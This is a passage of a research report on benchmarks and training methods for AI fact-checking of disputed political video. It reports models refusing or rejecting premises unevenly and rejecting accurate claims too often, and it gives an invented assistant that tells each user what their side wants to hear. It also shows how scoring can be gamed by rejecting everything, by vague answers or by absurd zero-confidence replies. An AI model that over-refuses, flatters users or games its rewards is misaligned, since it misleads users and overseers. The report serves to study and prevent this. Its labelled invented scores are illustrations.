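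*Poli-Bias* (2026) comes closer to the swap test. It gave seven open models 5,600 pairs of prompts in which different countries took legally equivalent actions. Every model treated countries in tension or active conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the difference arose because the models refused to answer or rejected the premise more often for some countries than for others.

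### Tests of video fact-checking

The older video benchmarks mostly test verdicts on a fixed set of posts. *HyperClaim* (2026) reports the best accuracy on three of them, FakeSV, FakeTT and FakeVV, for a system trained on the task. But a version given only text was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for text and video. A system can therefore score fairly well on such a test without processing any footage.

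Published scores are also difficult to compare. *MMFact* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that detection methods often prepare their data differently and use different supporting material. A better score may therefore come from a better transcript rather than a better detector. *MMFact* provides 47 detectors and baselines with shared materials so that researchers can compare them fairly.

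The benchmark by Yu and colleagues requires searching the web, but it is small and mainly in English. According to *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026), earlier work had not combined video, several languages and checking against evidence.

*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 25,000 claims in 54 languages, with 5,334 videos, from 104 fact-checking organisations. It scores separately whether the picture or video is authentic, whether the claim gives its context correctly, whether the claim is true, and whether the claim leaves out something crucial. Each score runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for complete uncertainty. The overall score is the worst of the last three and excludes authenticity, so a claim that correctly describes a fake video as fake can still count as sound.

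The benchmark measures the squared difference between a model's overall score and the correct one. Always answering 0 gives an error of about 1, and a confident answer in the wrong direction costs 4. Rothermel and colleagues consider an average error of 0.1 acceptable. No model reached that on claims from the first quarter of 2026:

| Model | All claims, no search | All claims, with search | Claims with video, with search |
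|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.453 | 0.183 | 0.210 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.632 | 0.275 | 0.332 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.887 | 0.318 | 0.354 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.701 | 0.353 | 0.437 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.636 | 0.388 | 0.443 |

Newer models may do better. The Gemini models processed the videos directly, but the others received five stills and a transcript, so the video scores aren't a fair comparison of the models' vision.

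Many models also rejected accurate claims too often. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's error was 0.643 on accurate claims and 0.132 on misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.6 did not have this problem, with errors of 0.161 and 0.202. Fact-checkers confirm so few claims that the researchers had to create most of the accurate ones by correcting misleading ones. Without these corrected claims, a model could have scored well by rejecting everything.

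This is the best existing base for testing assistants on footage, but it doesn't vary the political wording or follow a claim as evidence arrives. Full Fact is developing its own benchmark because no independent public body systematically checks whether AI services are accurate, transparent, timely, consistent and responsible. Its article on the trial gives no launch date.

### A proposed test for disputed footage

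No published test appears to combine video, evidence that grows over time and politically opposed users. The design below is a proposal, and all the results in it are invented.

When a clip first becomes contested, before they know how the dispute will end, testers would start saving the clip, the posts around it, other recordings, news reports and search results. Later they would keep the cases in which good evidence had settled at least some of the questions. About half the settled claims should be true, and the true answers should help the left and the right about equally often.

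They would then break each case into separate claims. "Thug attacks cop" might become "this is tonight's protest", "the man punched the officer" and "the officer pushed first". Claims about blame would stay in the test, but the correct answer would usually be that the footage can't settle them.

The assistant would answer three times, using only the evidence available after one hour, one day and one month. Its search tool would return only pages saved by each point, including false ones. Experienced investigators who don't know the outcome would first review the same material and mark which claims it can settle. Otherwise the test might penalise an assistant for not knowing something nobody could have known.

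Each question would come in neutral, left-leaning and right-leaning wording, in separate conversations and several times each. The assistant would first answer normally, then give a probability for each claim. Testers would report four scores, because each has a blind spot:

| Score | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the assistant puts more than 50% on the right answer | Whether it was 51% or 99% sure |
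| Brier score | The squared error of its stated probabilities | Whether its normal answer was clear |
| Useful answers | How often it answers claims the evidence can settle, and says so when the evidence can't | Whether the answers are right |
| Wording gap | How much its probability rises when the user's side would like the claim to be true | Errors that it makes for both sides |

For the Brier score, testers would treat a refusal on a settled claim as a probability of 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.25. The assistant then couldn't improve its score by skipping hard questions, but an honest refusal would carry a much smaller penalty than a confident mistake.

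The test would need a few hundred clips. If the wording gap has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across clips, the average over 400 clips has a standard error of one point, so testers could reliably detect an average gap of about three points. Ten claims about the same clip wouldn't count as ten independent cases, since one misread caption could affect them all.

### Two cases with scores

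The first case is the September 2025 clip from Full Fact's trial that four models mistook for the May 2026 march by Unite the Kingdom, a right-wing British movement. The left-leaning user asks, "Is the far right passing off old footage as today's march?" The right-leaning user asks, "Why is the media hiding today's huge turnout?" The table shows an invented assistant's stated probability that the clip shows the May march:

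| Evidence | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning | Average Brier score | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 40% | 55% | 70% | 0.32 | 30 points |
| One day | 15% | 20% | 45% | 0.09 | 30 points |
| One month | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.0004 | 0 points |

The claim is false, so each Brier score is the stated probability squared. The average for the first row, which covers the first hour, is (0.16 + 0.3025 + 0.49) ÷ 3, or about 0.32. This is worse than the 0.25 the assistant would have scored by always saying 50%. Its overall result still looks fairly good, with seven of nine answers right and a Brier score of 0.14. Testers should report the score for each time separately, because most people may ask when the assistant is least accurate.

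The second case is the invented city hall clip after one day, when two recordings contradict the police claim of a punch, which the inquiry later rejects. Four assistants give these probabilities for the punch:

| Assistant | Critic of the police asks | Supporter of the police asks | Brier score | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user | 5% | 75% | 0.28 | 70 points |
| Always hedges | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 points |
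| Believes the police | 85% | 85% | 0.72 | 0 points |
| Follows the recordings | 10% | 20% | 0.03 | 10 points |

Ranking by the wording gap alone would put the two assistants with no gap first, although one is useless and the other is badly wrong. The Brier score correctly ranks the last assistant best, and the gap shows that the user's politics still affect its answers a little.

The third assistant also shows why testers have to compare errors across cases. If it always accepts the police account, testers will never find the bias by varying the user's wording. They could find it by comparing the assistant's errors on claims that would help the police if true with its errors on claims that would hurt them. Clips with swapped captions, as in the swap test, would help separate bias from differences between the events.

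### What could distort the results

A model's training data may already include how a case ended. Rothermel and colleagues tested models without web search on claims from 2020 to 2026. The average error rose from roughly 0.6 for claims before a model's *knowledge cutoff*, the date its training data ends, to more than 0.8 for later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The same pattern appeared for text claims alone, so the growing share of videos among the claims can't explain it.

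Blocking later web pages doesn't ensure that an assistant is unaware of the outcome, because the model may have learned it in training. Testers need events from after the model's training cutoff and have to keep adding new ones. Rothermel and colleagues plan to add claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028. Testers can also use the frozen evidence to detect leakage. If an assistant does as well with one hour's evidence as with one month's, and human investigators don't, the assistant probably learned the outcome in training.

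The answer key can be wrong too, especially if it relies on an official body that is a party to the dispute. Suppose 5% of the key's answers are wrong. An assistant that was always right and completely certain would get a Brier score of 0.05. One that was equally accurate but said it was 95% sure each time would get a better (lower) score of 0.0475, so the faulty key would reward unnecessary doubt.

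Testers should accept an official finding of fact only if other people can check the evidence for it. The test could include the claim that Renee Good ran over Jonathan Ross, because the footage contradicts it, but not the question of whether the shooting was lawful. When investigators with different politics still disagree about a claim after examining all the evidence, testers should report results for that claim separately. These rules make the test somewhat easier than real life, because investigators are more likely to agree about events filmed by many cameras.

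Graders' political biases can affect their ratings. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they learned the same bias or because they both overrate neutral-sounding text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one seemed helpful and neutral but didn't engage with the request.

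One remedy is to mix graders. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used Claude, Grok, DeepSeek and Mistral partly because their political leanings differ, though studies disagree about which way Grok leans. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a commercial benchmark that predicts how a bipartisan group of experts would rate answers about the news for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. A mixed panel still judges facts poorly if its members haven't examined the evidence.

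The proposed test reduces this problem because software can calculate three of the four scores from the stated probabilities and the answer key. Graders would mainly judge whether the normal answer was clear and matched the stated probability. They shouldn't know which user asked the question, and testers could swap the political labels in an answer to check whether its grade changes.

### From a written norm to a trained model

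Training starts with a written norm, such as "state what the recordings show, give separate confidence for anything you infer, and don't let the user's politics change either". People or a model then write sample answers that follow it, and the developer can train the assistant to imitate these before it practises on its own. In the mathematics experiments in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), a warm-up of this kind on 500 examples of reasoning about uncertainty helped calibration but substantially reduced accuracy on unfamiliar subjects.

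Next, the model writes several answers to each question and a grader compares or scores them. In *preference learning*, the grader picks the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the one picked. In *reinforcement learning*, each answer gets a numerical reward. Damani and colleagues and Phan and colleagues both used a method that makes answers more likely if they score above the average for their question, and less likely otherwise. If four answers about a clip earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, so the first two become more likely.

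Anthropic's *character training* uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of traits, such as discussing politics objectively and explaining different perspectives. Anthropic also repeats its political guidance in the system prompt, but acknowledges that this doesn't always work.

One of the traits is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude "as being a conservative nor liberal". That trait suits a question about abortion policy better than one about a video. If the footage clearly supports one party's account, an accurate answer will sound partisan to some people. Anthropic also asks Claude to be factually accurate. The two aims can conflict, so a grader has to know which takes priority.

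Graders can train a model to be vague without intending to. Suppose a clear, correct finding about a shooting gets 9 out of 10 from graders whose side it helps and 3 from the others, for an average of 6. If "accounts differ" gets 7 from everyone, training will favour it. Choosing equal numbers of graders from each side doesn't help, because the vague answer scores higher by offending neither. Developers need to score factual accuracy against a known outcome and leave graders to judge tone and clarity.

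### Rewards for honest confidence

Ordinary training on questions with known answers gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A guess can raise the score but never lower it, so this scoring doesn't reward the model for admitting doubt. Damani and colleagues had the model state its confidence and subtracted the Brier score from the reward. With confidence q, a right answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q².

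If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence q equals p. An answer that is 90% likely to be right earns 0.81 on average, and one that is 60% likely earns 0.36. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Without the point for being right, it could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence.

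The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the evidence was often incomplete, as it is with a new clip. They then tested it on six other sets of questions:

| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error, trained task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
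|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Brier score added | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the trained task and barely reduced accuracy. It helped much less on the other tasks, where stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points, though this was far better than with the ordinary reward.

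Other researchers have reached the same reward in different ways. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives it by averaging over users who accept different risks of error. *ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model's stated confidence with a version of the Brier score and proves that the model scores best when it chooses the available confidence level closest to the true probability.

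A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied the method from Damani and colleagues to a newer small model, Qwen3-8B. Calibration error fell, but the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Before training, the model nearly always gave similar, high confidence values, so training had few chances to reward low ones. Damani and colleagues did see better separation, so the outcome seems to depend on the model and the task. For questions about footage, developers could train the model on sample answers with a wide range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins.

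A model that is well calibrated on old cases may not be on breaking news. When the police and ten newspapers agree on a claim in an old case, it may usually be true, because reporters have had time to check it. In the first hour after an event, all ten may be repeating the police, so a model that learned to say 95% from old cases would be overconfident. *CALIBER* (2026) improved calibration on two sets of questions unlike its training data, but concludes that calibration on unfamiliar material "remains challenging". Training on only the evidence available one hour after an event should reduce the problem, though nobody appears to have tested this with footage.

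Later training can also undo calibration. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) reports on a model trained to use tools and then trained on chemistry. With one standard method, the model regained its accuracy in chemistry but had a calibration error of 0.513. A method designed to preserve calibration reached the same accuracy with a calibration error of 0.126. A company therefore has to repeat the calibration test after each update, even if accuracy hasn't changed.

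### Rewards for consistency

Phan and colleagues trained a model to treat the two political sides alike. They measured whether it used similar framing for both sides and whether it was directly helpful to both. They used both measures because a model rewarded only for similar framing learns to hedge, refuse or present both sides of everything, while one rewarded only for helpfulness learns to adopt whatever slant the user's request contains.

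For framing, the researchers generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic and gave the highest reward to answers midway between them. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score rather than adding the two, so that a perfectly balanced answer with no content would earn nothing.

The researchers trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each goal. Its framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0% for framing and 76.3% for helpfulness. The trained model also scored 98% on Anthropic's paired prompts, up from 82%. By contrast, when the researchers only gave Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness, framing improved but helpfulness fell by about as much.

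Rewarding an assistant for giving the midpoint between left-leaning and right-leaning answers is risky for questions of fact. Suppose the left-leaning answer says a man didn't punch an officer and the right-leaning answer says he did. The midpoint is "it is unclear whether he did", which is false balance if two recordings show his hands throughout. Phan and colleagues say their method preserves consensus positions, but the evidence in a day-old video may be clear before any consensus forms.

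Settled claims don't need a separate reward for consistency, because the Brier score already penalises giving users different probabilities for the same claim. If two users get probabilities that differ by 2d, the average Brier score is the squared error of the midpoint plus d². The assistant that agreed with each user about the punch gave probabilities of 5% and 75%. The midpoint is 40% and d is 35 points, so the score is 0.16 + 0.1225, or about 0.28. Giving both users the same probability would remove the second term, but the assistant can reduce the first only by moving the midpoint toward the truth. Developers could then use the midpoint reward only for questions of value, where it does less harm.

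### Practice with search and provenance tools

A model can practise checking clips in the same frozen setting as the proposed test, but with different cases. It searches, compares recordings, reads any Content Credentials and then states its probabilities. *FactGuard* (2026) trains an agent by reinforcement learning to detect video misinformation. On the older benchmarks, though, *HyperClaim*, whose verdicts don't depend on tool calls, was six to eight points more accurate than an earlier video system trained by reinforcement learning. Those benchmarks supply the material in advance, so they can't measure how much searching would help with a new clip.

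Rewarding a model for the number of searches it makes would be a poor way to train it. In Anthropic's election tests, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web for 92% of questions about the US midterms and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 95%. Search rates are a useful check that a model recognises when its knowledge is out of date, but a model can search and still ignore what it finds. More searching can also make answers worse. In tests by Yu and colleagues, accuracy peaked at six rounds, after which irrelevant results misled the models.

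Rewarding the final answer avoids these problems but can reinforce lucky guesses. Developers can partly prevent this by checking the model's log. If the model claims to have compared a clip with an earlier upload, the log should show that it opened both. A grader can then check whether the upload supports the model's finding.

Stating its confidence during the search could help the assistant decide whether to keep searching. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained a small agent to predict whether it would succeed at simulated household tasks. Rewards related to the Brier score cut its calibration error from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Training it only to use the right format didn't help. On the tasks where its early predictions were most confident, its success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, so even those predictions were often wrong.

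The choice of practice clips matters as much as the reward. If every genuine clip had Content Credentials and every fake lacked them, the model would learn to treat ordinary eyewitness video as suspect. The practice set should include genuine clips without credentials, signed clips with false captions, and old footage that the search tool can't find.
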